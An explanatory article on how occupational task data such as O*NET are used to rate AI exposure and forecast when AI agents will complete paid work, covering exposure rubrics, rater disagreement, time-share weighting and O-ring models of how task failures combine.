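# Using occupational task data to forecast when AI agents will complete real paid work

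## Jobs as lists of tasks, and what a forecast has to predict

Occupational task data describe each job as a list of the things its workers do. Government labor agencies compile these lists, and economists have long used them to study how machines change employment. In the 2020s, researchers also used them to judge which work artificial intelligence (AI) could do, build tests from that work, and forecast when AI agents will complete it without help. An AI agent is a program that plans its own steps towards a goal and uses software tools, such as a browser or a spreadsheet, to carry them out. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford survey of workers and AI researchers, excludes physical robots from its definition of an agent, which leaves roughly the work a person could do at a computer.

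### Technology acts on tasks

A new machine usually takes over only some of the activities in an occupation, and the rest of the job changes around them. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, gave this idea the form that most later work uses. They treated work as a series of tasks, such as moving an object, performing a calculation or resolving a discrepancy, and asked which of these a computer could do. Cash machines, for example, took over many of a bank teller's functions, although they could not verify a signature or make polite conversation. Someone who asked only whether a machine could be a bank teller would have said no and missed this change.

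The three economists' main distinction, for the computers of their day, was between routine and nonroutine tasks. A machine can do a routine task, such as monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line, by following explicit rules. For a nonroutine task, nobody understands the rules well enough to write them down. Their examples were driving through city traffic and reading the scrawl on a personal check, which most adults do easily without being able to explain how. Software now reads checks and drives taxis. Modern AI systems learn from examples, so they do not need written rules. Researchers still ask task by task what machines can do, but the original answer is out of date.

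The formal model is short. An economy produces output Q from routine and nonroutine tasks:

Q = (R + C)¹⁻ᵝ × Nᵝ

Here R is labor on routine tasks, N is labor on nonroutine tasks, C is computer capital, and β, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of nonroutine work. R and C share a bracket because a computer can replace routine labor unit for unit. Firms will therefore pay for routine labor only what the equivalent computing costs, so the routine wage falls with the price of computers. Nonroutine labor, which is outside the bracket, becomes more productive as routine input grows, so its relative wage rises and some workers move into it. The falling price of computers drives these changes, and the economists took that price from outside the model. Their task data could suggest where computers would spread, but not when.

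The economists tested whether task content predicted where computers were adopted, using 140 US industries. They compared each industry's share of routine tasks in 1960, when computers were rare, with its rank in computer use in 1997. On the fitted line, an industry with a routine share 10 percentage points higher in 1960 ranked 19 points higher in 1997, which corresponds to about 13 points more computer use on the job. The relationship is statistically solid (a slope of 1.85 with a standard error of 0.48), but it explains only a tenth of the variation between industries. Task content was a real but weak predictor of adoption, in a test where the economists already knew the outcome.

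They also estimated that shifts in tasks could explain 60% of the growth in relative demand for college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998, and that changes within occupations whose names stayed the same made up almost half of that effect. *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes the shift as lying "overwhelmingly" within occupations and industries, but the 2003 figure for occupations doesn't support so strong a claim. Even a share of almost half means that the number of people with a given job title can hold steady while machines take over much of what they used to do.

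### The O*NET database

The 2003 study took its ratings from the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, for which government examiners observed workplaces in person. The dictionary's successor is O*NET, a free database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. The current version, 31.0, came out in August 2026 and holds 18,838 task statements across 1,016 occupation titles. Each statement is one line naming something workers do, and it belongs to only one occupation, so nurses' record-keeping and barbers' record-keeping are listed separately.

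Most of the ratings come from people who do the job. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Establishment Work Activities Questionnaire* (2025) defines a task as "an action or set of actions performed together to accomplish an objective". The version for registered nurses lists 29 tasks. For each one, nurses mark whether it is relevant to their current job. If so, they rate how often they do it, on a seven-step scale from once a year or less to hourly or more, and how important it is, on a five-step scale from "not important" to "extremely important". They can also add up to five tasks missing from the list.

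These answers become three figures, which the database's help page, *Scales, Ratings, and Standardized Scores*, defines:

- Relevance is the percentage of surveyed workers who say the task is relevant to their job.
- Frequency is the spread of their answers over the seven steps.
- Importance is the average of the ratings from 1 to 5. The public website converts it to a scale of 0 to 100 by subtracting the lowest possible rating, dividing by the range and multiplying by 100, so an average of 3 becomes 50.

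A task counts as "core" if at least 67% of workers call it relevant and its average importance is at least 3 out of 5. Every other rated task is "supplemental". The *Task Ratings* file covers 911 occupations. The August 2026 release included new ratings for 205 of them, so most ratings are older.

Data entry keyers make a convenient example, because the occupation is small, takes place in an office and looks easy to automate. This is the full list from O*NET's *Data Entry Keyers* as it stood in January 2026, with the longer statements abridged:

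| Task | Importance (0–100) | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Locate and correct data entry errors, or report them to supervisors | 96 | Core |
| Compile, sort and check data before entry | 93 | Core |
| Compare data with source documents, or re-enter it to find errors | 89 | Core |
| Store completed documents in appropriate locations | 85 | Core |
| Select materials needed for work assignments | 85 | Core |
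| Read source documents (checks, sales reports, bills) and enter the data | 88 | Supplemental |
| Maintain logs of activities and completed work | 80 | Supplemental |
| Load machines with paper, cards, disks, tape or Braille media | 63 | Supplemental |
| Resolve garbled messages, using cryptographic procedures and equipment | 60 | Supplemental |

For data entry keyers, the task closest to the occupation's name, reading documents and entering the data, is classed as supplemental. Its importance score of 88 converts to about 4.5 out of 5, far above the cut-off for core tasks, so it must have missed core status because fewer than 67% of the surveyed workers said it was relevant to their job. The reason is unclear, but it may be the wording, since the full statement mentions canceled checks, tapes and disks. Some researchers give supplemental tasks half the weight of core ones, which here discounts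 the activity that most people would take to be the job.

Handel (2016), in _Stärken und Grenzen des O*NET-Models_, finds many of O*NET's questions and answer options vague or too complicated, though the ratings correlate sensibly with wages. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that workers rate a task's importance without being given a definition of importance. The survey also doesn't cover how long a task takes, so researchers have to estimate its time share, the fraction of a worker's hours spent on it.

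A bigger difficulty for testing AI is that a task statement describes a general kind of work, while an agent can only attempt a particular piece of it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues distinguish a task, such as writing fiction or nonfiction prose, from an instance of it, such as writing the third chapter of a certain novel. "Locate and correct data entry errors" could mean checking ten typed forms or ten thousand handwritten ones. Whoever turns that statement into a test has to supply the documents, the instructions and a standard for acceptable work, and these choices can make the test easy or hard. Two tests based on the same task statement can therefore give quite different pictures of what an agent can do.

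### Four questions about the same task

One of the 21 tasks in O*NET's *Payroll and Timekeeping Clerks* is to review time sheets and other records and sort out payroll discrepancies. People who ask whether AI "can do" this may have any of four questions in mind:

1. Could AI help with the task?
2. Can AI deliver the finished work unaided?
3. Is AI cheaper than a person, at the same quality?
4. Do firms use AI for it?

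An exposure rating is a judgment, usually based on reading the task statement, of whether AI could speed up the task or do it. The standard is low, since software that flags suspicious time sheets and leaves the clerk to investigate them would be enough for a task to count as exposed.

Delivering work unaided is a much stricter requirement than helping with it. Shao and colleagues offer a five-level scale of how much human involvement an agent needs. At H1 the agent handles the task entirely on its own. At H2 it needs minimal human input, at H3 person and agent are equal partners, at H4 the agent cannot succeed without human input, and at H5 it needs a person's involvement throughout. AI is helping at H2, H3 and H4, but only H1 counts as unaided delivery. The researchers had 52 AI experts judge which level was feasible for each of 844 computer-based tasks. The experts' agreement was moderate,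 at 0.51 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They were judging the agents of early 2025, so their ratings are now more dated than the scale.

An agent that passes a test of completing work unaided can still cost more than a clerk, because the firm pays for more than running the model. Suppose, with invented figures, that each attempt by an agent costs $5, that checking the result takes $20 worth of a clerk's time, and that half the attempts pass. If the agent tries again after each failure, an accepted result costs $50 on average, including $40 for checking. The firm also pays last-mile costs, the expense of fitting a capable system to its own data, rules and quality needs.

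How much people use AI for their work can differ greatly from how much they want that work automated. Shao and colleagues compared their survey with records from December 2024 and January 2025 for Claude.ai, the chatbot of the AI company Anthropic. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for 1.26% of its usage. These are early figures from one product, and workers may want a tool that can't do the work. Usage can also overstate what AI can do unaided, because people use chatbots for work that the chatbots could never finish alone.

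In the phrase "agents complete real economic work", "real economic work" means work of a kind that an employer or client pays for, and "complete" means going from the client's brief to a finished product with no human help. The finished file or product is the deliverable, and graders can judge it without considering how the agent produced it. A deliverable often involves several task statements. For example, a client who buys a monthly payroll run wants correct hours, wages, deductions and payslips together, but the database lists these in several separate statements.

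A language model by itself produces text. To open a time sheet, run a calculation or save a file, it needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and a way to act over many steps. The same model may fail with a poor scaffold and succeed with a better one, so test results and forecasts apply to the model and scaffold together. A forecast can be checked later only if it states which kinds of work it covers, what share of projects the agents must complete, who judges the deliverables and against what standard. "Agents will do most office work by 2030" leaves these points open, so two honest people could disagree in 2030 about whether it came true.

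### Two routes to a forecast

Many AI forecasts start from synthetic benchmarks. These tests are called synthetic because people made their problems to measure AI instead of taking them from paid work, not because a computer wrote them. A program usually does the scoring. For example, GSM8K, which OpenAI released in 2021, has about 8,500 school-level arithmetic word problems by human writers. Each answer is a number, so a program can mark thousands of attempts in minutes.

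The usual forecast from such tests fits a curve to the scores of successive models by release date and extends it. Its main advantage is that dozens of models have taken the same tests under similar conditions, which gives enough points to fit a trend. But once models get nearly everything right, as the best now do on GSM8K, their scores can't show much further progress. The forecaster also has to judge which score corresponds to finishing a client's project, because the benchmark doesn't establish that link. Some researchers try to establish it by measuring a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a given probability.

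The alternative is to test agents directly on work from occupations and the market. Some researchers ask professionals to write up assignments from their own jobs, using occupational lists to choose which jobs to cover. Others collect projects that clients have already paid for, as with the Remote Labor Index, a test made from freelance work. Experienced people then compare the agent's deliverable with a professional's. These tests are much closer to paid work, because each item is a piece of such work or a close copy. But human grading is slow and expensive, so they have fewer items, and they are recent, so there are few dates from which to estimate a trend. Selection is also a problem, because work that fits in a folder of files, with a clear brief and end, is easier to turn into a test than work that depends on months of talking to colleagues, and it may well be easier for agents too.

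Neither route is better by definition. A narrow test with a long, steady record could predict paid work better than a realistic test with three data points, if skill on the narrow test carries over to paid work. Settling this requires using both routes to forecast the share of new paid projects that later agents will complete, before the results are known, and then comparing the forecasts with the results.

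## Ratings of which tasks AI could do

A rater can judge a task description in seconds, without an AI system attempting the work. Because rating nearly every task statement in O*NET takes little effort, ratings of exposure appeared years before anyone tested agents on paid projects. Many claims about the share of jobs that AI will affect are still based on these ratings.

### The first indices

Four indices from before ChatGPT are still common points of comparison. Frey and Osborne (2017) had experts label the occupations whose potential for automation they felt sure about, then used a statistical classifier to estimate the rest. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2018) linked AI capabilities to the abilities that O*NET lists for each occupation. Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) wrote a rubric for scoring how suitable work activities are for machine learning. Webb (2020) compared the text of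 tasks with the text of patents for software, robots and AI, so an occupation scores high if its tasks resemble patented inventions. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, reviewed these efforts and built mainly on the rubric approach, which they applied to large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT.

### Halving the time

Eloundou's team, three of whose four members worked at OpenAI, counted a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, would let a person finish it in half the time or less at the same quality. Quality is the same if the recipient of the work "would not notice or care about LLM assistance". The rubric has three main categories:

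- **E0, no exposure.** The model would not halve the time, or it would lower the quality. Tasks that need a lot of in-person contact also belong here.
- **E1, direct exposure.** A chat window such as ChatGPT's is enough to halve the time.
- **E2, exposure through added software.** The chat window is not enough, but it is easy to imagine software built on the model that would halve the time.

Raters also used a label, E3, for tasks that need a system able to view or create images. The team merged E3 with E2 in all its analyses.

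The rubric describes an early-2023 model that can take in about 2,000 words and knows no facts from the past year. Summarizing a longer document therefore counted as E2. Today's models can read far longer documents and search the web without extra software, so many E2 tasks would now be rated E1.

The rubric's examples show how much judgment the labels require. Repairing faulty products after an inspection is rated E0 because it requires manual work. Computer scientists' task of applying theory to create new technology is rated E1. Allergists' task of prescribing medication is rated E2, although the explanation adds that a human must still make the final decision.

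Each occupation then gets three scores, which are shares of its tasks:

α = E1

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

ζ = E1 + E2

Eloundou and colleagues treat α as a lower bound and ζ as an upper bound. By default they use β, which gives half weight to tasks that need added software, to allow for the extra investment that software would take. In most of their calculations, a core task counts twice as much as a supplemental one.

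The nine tasks of data entry keyers show how the scores work. The labels below follow the rubric's wording but are illustrative, not the published labels.

| Task | Weight | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct entry errors or report them | 2 | E2 | Needs access to the firm's records |
| Compile, sort and check data | 2 | E2 | Needs access to the firm's files |
| Compare data with source documents | 2 | E2 | Needs to read scanned pages |
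| Store completed documents | 2 | E0 | Physical filing |
| Select materials for assignments | 2 | E0 | Physical handling |
| Read source documents and enter the data | 1 | E2 | Needs to read scanned pages |
| Maintain logs of work | 1 | E1 | A chatbot can write these from notes |
| Load machines | 1 | E0 | Physical handling |
| Resolve garbled messages | 1 | E0 | Needs special equipment |

The weights add up to 14. Only the logs are rated E1, so α is 1/14, or 7%. The E2 tasks have a combined weight of 7, so β is (1 + 3.5)/14, or 32%, and ζ is (1 + 7)/14, or 57%. If a second rater thought that a chatbot alone could halve the time for compiling and sorting data, α would triple to 21% and β would rise to 39%, while ζ would stay at 57%.

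### Who did the rating

Both people and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, applied the rubric. Eloundou's team labeled a large sample themselves and hired annotators who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI. The team acknowledges that these annotators did not come from a diverse range of occupations. The annotators mostly rated O*NET's 2,087 "detailed work activities", general descriptions that several occupations can share, and usually did not know which occupations they were judging. GPT-4 rated every task statement.

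People and GPT-4 largely agreed on which tasks AI might speed up, but not on which of those it could speed up without new software. They agreed 82% of the time on whether a task was exposed at all, as E1 or E2, when chance would give about 50%, and the correlation between their ratings was 0.65. They agreed 81% of the time on whether a task was E1, but each put only about 15% of tasks in E1, and random labels at that rate would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation for E1 was only 0.22.

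Using β, Eloundou and colleagues estimated that 80% of US workers are in occupations where at least 10% of tasks are exposed, and 19% are in occupations where at least 50% are. These figures are among the most cited in the debate about AI and jobs.

### How the count of exposed workers moves

The results depend heavily on the half weight given to E2, which nobody measured. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) recalculated the number of exposed workers for weights from 0 to 1. They also had seven freely downloadable language models re-rate all 18,796 tasks under an updated rubric, which assumes an agent that can browse the web and use office software. The table gives the number of US workers, in millions, in occupations that score above 0.5.

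| Weight on E2 | GPT-4's 2023 labels | Seven models' 2026 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 |

The count from the 2023 labels runs from 5.5 million to 74.1 million, depending on the weight. The weight matters less with the newer labels, because the seven models put only 12% to 24% of tasks in E2 or E3, compared with 41% for GPT-4. Mouchel and colleagues call the weight a normative choice that no data can settle, which seems too strong for a forecast. Whether someone has built the software that an E2 task needs by a given date, and whether it halves the time, are factual questions. The rubric doesn't specify a date, and the half weight stands in for one.

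The ratings also depend on the prompt. When the researchers gave the seven models only the occupation, task and rubric, the ratings put 69 million workers above the threshold. That number fell to 39 million when the researchers added passages from news and research, facts about the workplace, and an instruction to judge each task by the part that takes the most time. Some occupations' scores also changed a lot from 2023. For example, in a version of the index fitted to records of people using Claude, court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21 and paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86.

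Changing the rater can have a similar effect. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Yin and coauthors gave the original rubric to ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. The three models' average exposure scores differed by a factor of 3.6. Their scores differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work.

Raters disagree partly because some score more generously than others. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) rates which tasks AI could master through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward. Three models gave a zero to almost the same share of tasks, between 42.8% and 43.9%. On the remaining tasks, one model's scores averaged 59.6 and the other two averaged about 52. Raters who differ only in generosity still rank occupations in much the same order, so their ratings are good enough for comparing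 occupations. But a forecaster who wants to know what share of projects agents will finish needs the actual level of the scores, which the raters disagree about.

### Ratings with dates attached

A rating reflects the AI available when it was made. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026) rate the same work at four stages of AI in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, first released in 2025 and since revised. The stages are machine learning before chatbots, chatbots, reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and agents. They date the start of widespread workplace use to March 2023 for chatbots, January 2025 for reasoning models and January 2026 for agents.

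They first had a language model split each O*NET task into three to six subtasks and estimate the share of the task's time that each one takes, which produced 99,157 subtasks. Preparing a tax return, for example, involves gathering the client's documents, computing taxable income, entering the data, reviewing the return, talking to the client and authorizing the submission. Three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, then rated every subtask at every stage on three points:

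- A: how much of the time AI could save
- B: whether AI could complete the subtask to a professional standard without a person
- C: whether people keep an advantage because the subtask needs physical presence, trust, legal authority or expert judgment

The researchers average the answers by time share, so that each becomes a number from 0 to 100 for the whole task. The exposure score is then

E = [A + B + (100 − C)] / 3

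Suppose, with invented ratings, that AI could save 60% of the time on a tax return and do 40% of the work alone, and that people keep an advantage on 35%. The score is (60 + 40 + 65)/3 = 55. Reading 55 as the share of the work AI could do alone would overstate that share, which is 40%.

Average exposure across occupations rises from about 12 before chatbots to 27 with chatbots, 36 with reasoning models and 45 with agents. The rating for unaided completion, B, rises most at the agent stage. The three AI models that gave the ratings also disagree most about this stage, with OpenAI's model scoring agents lowest and Anthropic's scoring them highest. All three rated the earlier stages in hindsight, from written descriptions, so the rising scores don't show that raters could have predicted the progress.

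### What workers want and what robots cost

Shao and colleagues compared their experts' ratings with the views of 1,500 workers in 104 occupations. The workers first described their jobs in a recorded interview. Then they rated, on a five-point scale, how much they would want an AI system to do tasks they knew if it could do them completely. The average rating was above the midpoint for 46.1% of the 844 tasks. The most common reason for a favorable rating was freeing up time for more valuable work, cited in 69% of favorable ratings.

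Combining these wishes with the experts' view of current capability gives four zones:

| | Workers want it | Workers don't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Experts think AI can do it | "Green light" | "Red light" |
| Experts think AI can't yet do it | Research opportunity | Low priority |

The researchers also matched tasks to companies backed by the startup investor Y Combinator, and 41% of the matches fell in the two zones where workers don't want automation. The expert half of the comparison is shaky because the experts agreed only moderately on capability (0.54, about the same as on the human-involvement scale), even though the researchers added reviews to bring divergent ratings closer together. Workers' wishes may affect how quickly firms adopt agents, but they are not evidence of whether an agent could finish the work.

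Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) adds prices to its ratings of which tasks robots can do. It estimates that today's robots can perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the US, which make up 34% of all working hours, though mostly in limited settings. The Korean journalist 최 (2026) explains in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* that Anthropic's index separates robots that need a purpose-built space, such as an assembly line, from those that can work in an orderly warehouse or on open roads.

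Robots are cost-competitive with people on only 0.3% of job tasks. A robot with cameras can weld, for example, but someone also has to move large parts, climb ladders and check quality. 최 reports that automating this surrounding work as well would cost about five times as much as a person. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate of about 3% a year, Anthropic expects the cost-competitive share to reach 10% in 40 years, when prices would be about 70% lower than today.

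Over the past 50 years, wages and employment fell more in jobs that the index rates as more exposed to robots. This suggests that exposure to robots eventually affects workers, but trade and other technologies changed many of the same jobs, and a correlation over decades can't show when any particular change happened. The researchers also estimate that in a typical year, robots became able to do about 2% of the physical work they couldn't yet do. At that pace, half of the work that is beyond robots today would still be beyond them in 34 years.

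### Do the scores predict anything?

The indices tend to disagree when they focus on different technologies. Earlier indices, together with wages, explain 60% to 72% of the variation in Eloundou and colleagues' scores for exposure to language models. But with the other measures held constant, occupations that score high on Webb's robot index or Frey and Osborne's automation index tend to have lower exposure scores. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025), which builds on the observation that machines often struggle with things people find easy, also correlates negatively with Frey and Osborne's index. These negative correlations make sense because robots take over manual work, while language models mostly write, summarize and program. Indices that focus on similar technology can agree closely. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.83 between exposure to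 language models and the AI index of Felten's team.

Ratings made for one generation of technology may be of little use for the next. Dominski and colleagues compared exposure scores with a survey in which workers in 141 occupations reported whether they use generative AI at work, weighting occupations by the number of respondents.

| Score | Correlation with reported AI use |
|---|---|
| Machine learning before chatbots | −0.01 |
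| Chatbots | 0.40 |
| Reasoning models | 0.57 |
| Agents | 0.57 |
| Rise in exposure from chatbots to reasoning models | 0.77 |
| ζ, from Eloundou's team | 0.73 |
| Felten's language-model index | 0.70 |

The simple score from 2023 does about as well as the best newer ones. All the good scores seem to benefit from the large difference between desk work and manual work. Differences between 22 broad occupational groups, such as office support and construction, account for three-quarters of the variation in Dominski's measure of rising exposure.

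Among tasks that AI might plausibly do, the 2023 labels are much less informative. Mouchel and colleagues tested whether the labels rank tasks for which people use Claude above tasks for which they don't. For a randomly chosen pair with one task of each kind, the 2023 labels ranked the task for which people use Claude higher 77% of the time, counting ties as half. This figure is inflated because Anthropic's measure of use counts only tasks that the 2023 labels already marked as exposed. Among exposed tasks alone, the figure was 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The figures for the seven newer models were 64% to 67%.

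Lambert and Schindler object that exposure scores are hard to separate from the use of other software and from remote work. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) discusses this objection, but still finds that exposure predicts reported use of AI when it compares workers in the same broad occupational class.

Evidence on employment is weaker. *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (Frank, Ahn and Moro, 2025) compares AI exposure indices from a decade of research. According to the summary by Lund and colleagues, no single index predicted unemployment risk well, and some correlated negatively with others. A combination of five explained 29.8% of the variation in risk between occupations. It added 18 percentage points to what education, skills and region already explained. The combination gives more weight to the indices that carry the most information about unemployment, so it needs testing on later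 years before it is used to forecast.

Lund and colleagues report that the first version of the study by Dominski's team linked a 10-point rise in exposure to a fall in employment of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points. The current version, which covers the three years to the first half of 2026, finds no clear change in total employment. But among workers under 30, employment fell by about 8% for each standard-deviation increase in exposure (about 12 points). Most of that decline came from office and customer service jobs, not from the technical jobs in which AI advanced most. At least half of the decline remained when the team checked for the effect of remote work.

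None of these outcomes shows whether AI can complete work unaided, which is what the forecast needs. For example, employers can cut hiring because AI helps their existing staff work faster.

### Potential and completion

The halving test doesn't always match whether AI can complete a task alone. Suppose a report takes an analyst four hours. If AI drafts it in minutes and the analyst spends 90 minutes repairing the draft, the task passes the test, even though no client would have accepted the draft. If an agent instead produces a correct report nine times out of ten, but the analyst needs three hours to check each one, the task fails the test, although the agent usually succeeds alone. In their own checks, Eloundou and colleagues found that the 50% threshold corresponded closely to whether the model could do the core of a task or nearly all of it. That brings exposure closer to completion,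 but a model that does only the core of a task still hasn't produced a deliverable, as the allergist example shows.

An exposure label also doesn't show how reliably an agent can do a task, so a task could be labeled E1 whether an agent gets 60% of the steps right or 99%. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) turned 130 O*NET tasks from nine occupations into almost 5,000 workplace scenarios and had an agent attempt them with simulated software. The agent made about 60% of the required tool calls correctly and scored 4.08 out of 5 on average for following the workflow, but it did well on every measure in only a small proportion of scenarios. The test is rough because one model, Kimi-k2.5, wrote the scenarios, attempted them and simulated the tools, but it still measures performance, which the labels leave out.

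Defenders of exposure scores can fairly reply that the scores were only meant to measure potential. Eloundou and colleagues wrote that they made no predictions about when people would develop or adopt the technology, and they did not distinguish between AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them. By their β measure, language models could speed up 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, while Anthropic found that Claude's actual use covered 33%. Defenders would expect this gap, because a measure of potential should exceed actual use. Dominski and colleagues add that use depends on the choices of workers and firms, whereas researchers can rate every occupation as soon as a new model appears.

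This reply defends the original study well, but it makes the scores harder to use as forecasts. A task's E2 label would be consistent with agents doing the task perfectly in 2027, and also with no agent being able to do it in 2030, because someone might build the missing software in 2035.

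## How results on single tasks add up to a whole job

Even with an accurate score for every task, scoring the whole job requires deciding how much each task counts and how a failure on one task affects the rest of the work. Eloundou's team took a weighted average, which counts a failure as a loss on that task alone. An agent can therefore score highly on a job without ever delivering anything a client would accept.

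### Weighting tasks by time

Employers mostly pay for hours, so time share is the natural weight. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimate it from two quantities:

hours per day on a task = times per day a worker does it × hours it takes each time

O*NET's frequency ratings show how often workers do each task. "Hourly or more" becomes seven times a day, "several times daily" becomes two, and rarer tasks become fractions. No public dataset records how long each task takes to do once. When the researchers asked a language model for these times directly, its answers implied more hours than people work. They therefore asked it only which of two tasks takes longer, and turned its answers into a ranking. They also required an occupation's tasks to fill seven hours a day, leaving an hour of the standard day for breaks and unlisted activities.

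Suppose, with invented figures, that a job consists of a short task that comes up seven times a day and a longer one that comes up once. If the short task takes a hours and the long one b hours, then

7a + b = 7

If the short task takes 15 minutes, the long one takes 5.25 hours, or 75% of the day. If the short task takes 30 minutes, the long one takes 3.5 hours, or 50%. Both answers fit the ranking, so the researchers choose among such answers with a linear program, a method for finding the best solution within a set of limits. Here, the best solution is the one with the largest gap between the longest and shortest task.

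Real occupations have about 20 tasks, and the researchers require a minimum difference between neighbors in the ranking. Both narrow the range of possible solutions. Even so, the most different solution they could find for each occupation was on average 1.5 hours away from the published one, in a seven-hour day. In 64% of occupations, they had to drop part of the ranking because no solution satisfied all of it. The estimates are still better grounded than the older weights. Workers in five occupations ranked their own tasks by length, and their rankings correlated with the estimates at 0.50 to 0.66, about as well as individual workers agreed with their colleagues as a group.

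Weighting by time changes some occupations' exposure dramatically:

| Occupation | Share of tasks exposed | Share of hours exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Massage therapists | 44% | 16% |
| Forest and conservation workers | 29% | 4% |
| Insurance claims and policy clerks | 80% | 68% |
| Data entry keyers | 77% | 94% |
| Actuaries | 37% | 89% |

AI can help massage therapists write treatment plans and keep records, but they spend most of their hours on other things. Actuaries have many tasks that involve negotiating or explaining, but spend most of their time analyzing statistics and calculating premiums. When tasks are weighted by hours instead of by whether they are core or supplemental, 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations drop out of the top 25. Nine of those 11 are clerical or customer service jobs, and the occupations that replace them include actuaries, economists and computer programmers.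 The split between core and supplemental tasks explains only 1.3% of the variation in the estimated share of time workers spend on each task, so it is a poor substitute for those estimates.

### Adding up the savings

With time shares in hand, the simplest way to get from tasks to a job is to add up the savings:

S = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … + sₙgₙ

Here s is the share of the job's time that a task takes, g is the fraction of that task's time that AI saves, and S is the fraction of the whole job's time saved. If the worker fills the freed time with more of the same work, output per hour rises by a factor of 1/(1 − S).

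If AI halves the time for every exposed task, massage therapists, who spend 16% of their time on such tasks, save 8% of their time (S = 8%), so their output per hour rises by 9%. Exposed tasks make up 44% of the tasks in their job, and using that share instead would give a rise of 28%. For actuaries, the time share gives a rise of 80% and the task share gives 23%. Weighting by task share instead of time share can therefore overstate or understate the gain by a factor of about three.

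The additive model works well for tasks that don't depend on each other, such as answering separate customer emails. Imas argues in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that the tasks in most jobs do depend on each other. A cook who follows most of a recipe, or a programmer whose code partly works, has not produced most of the value. A model of such work has to account for one bad task spoiling the others.

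### Multiplying the qualities

The economist Michael Kremer published such a model in 1993 and called it the O-ring theory, after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply it to AI. A job has n tasks, and its output Y is the product of their qualities:

Y = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

The quality of each task a person does is a × h, where h is the time spent on it and a is the worker's productivity. A worker with H hours who spreads them evenly produces

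Y = (aH/n)ⁿ

Now let a machine do k of the tasks at quality θ. The worker divides the same hours among the n − k tasks that remain, so output becomes

Y = θᵏ × (aH/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

In a job with five tasks, units can be chosen so that the worker does each task at quality 1 and output is 1. A machine then takes over one task and does it worse than the worker, at quality 0.8. The worker now has 25% more time for each of the other four, which raises their quality to 1.25, so output is 0.8 × 1.25⁴, or 1.95. Output almost doubles, whereas in the additive model, freeing a fifth of the worker's time would raise it by at most 25%.

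Gans and Goldfarb call this gain the focus mechanism. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents and so puts more care into strategy. The two formulas show how much worse than the worker the machine can be before output falls. If one task of five is automated, the machine's quality needs to be only 41% of the worker's. If four are automated, the figure is 67%, and if all five are, it is 100%, because nobody is left to compensate. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure indices overstate how many workers AI will displace when tasks depend on each other in this way.

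The size of the focus effect depends on the assumption that quality rises in proportion to time spent. That may be roughly true of legal strategy up to a point, but a payroll clerk with twice as long to check a payslip can't make it twice as correct. The effect also requires a worker who can shift hours to the weak parts of a project. When an agent works alone, the quality of each task still multiplies into the quality of the whole, but no person can spend extra time on the weak parts to compensate. The O-ring model can therefore predict good results for people who work with AI and poor results for AI that works alone, and both predictions may be right for the same job.

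A task list may leave out some of what holds a job together. In 2013, Frey and Osborne put the probability of automation for accountants and auditors at 94%. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* points out that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics now expects that occupation to grow by 5% through 2034, while it expects bookkeeping clerks to decline by 6%. An accountant also signs the audit and bears legal responsibility for it, which ties the separate tasks together. These figures are projections, so they illustrate the argument but don't test it. In a comment quoted by Willison (2025), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan noted that AI had assisted radiologists without replacing them, even though he knew of no task at which they still beat it. Regulation could also explain this, but he suspected that the task model was incomplete.

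### Five tasks and one deliverable

An invented project that requires five tasks illustrates how the models differ. The table gives each task's share of a professional's time and the chance that an agent does it to an acceptable standard.

| Task | Time share | Agent's success rate | Time share × success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 90% | 36.0% |
| 2 | 25% | 80% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 15% | 70% | 10.5% |
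| 4 | 10% | 60% | 6.0% |
| 5 | 10% | 30% | 3.0% |
| Total | 100% | | 75.5% |

The weighted average is 75.5%, which sounds like an agent that does three-quarters of the job. If the client needs all five tasks done properly, and success on one is independent of success on the others, the chance of an acceptable deliverable is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.09

So the agent would deliver 9% of such projects. Both figures are correct. The average is the expected share of working hours that the agent covers acceptably, and the product is an automation rate, the share of projects it delivers.

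The 9% figure is based on the strong assumption that results on the five tasks are independent. An agent that understands the brief may do well on all five, and one that misreads it may fail several together, which would make the true automation rate higher than 9%. But the rate can't exceed 30%, far below the average of 75.5%, because the agent fails task 5 in 70% of projects.

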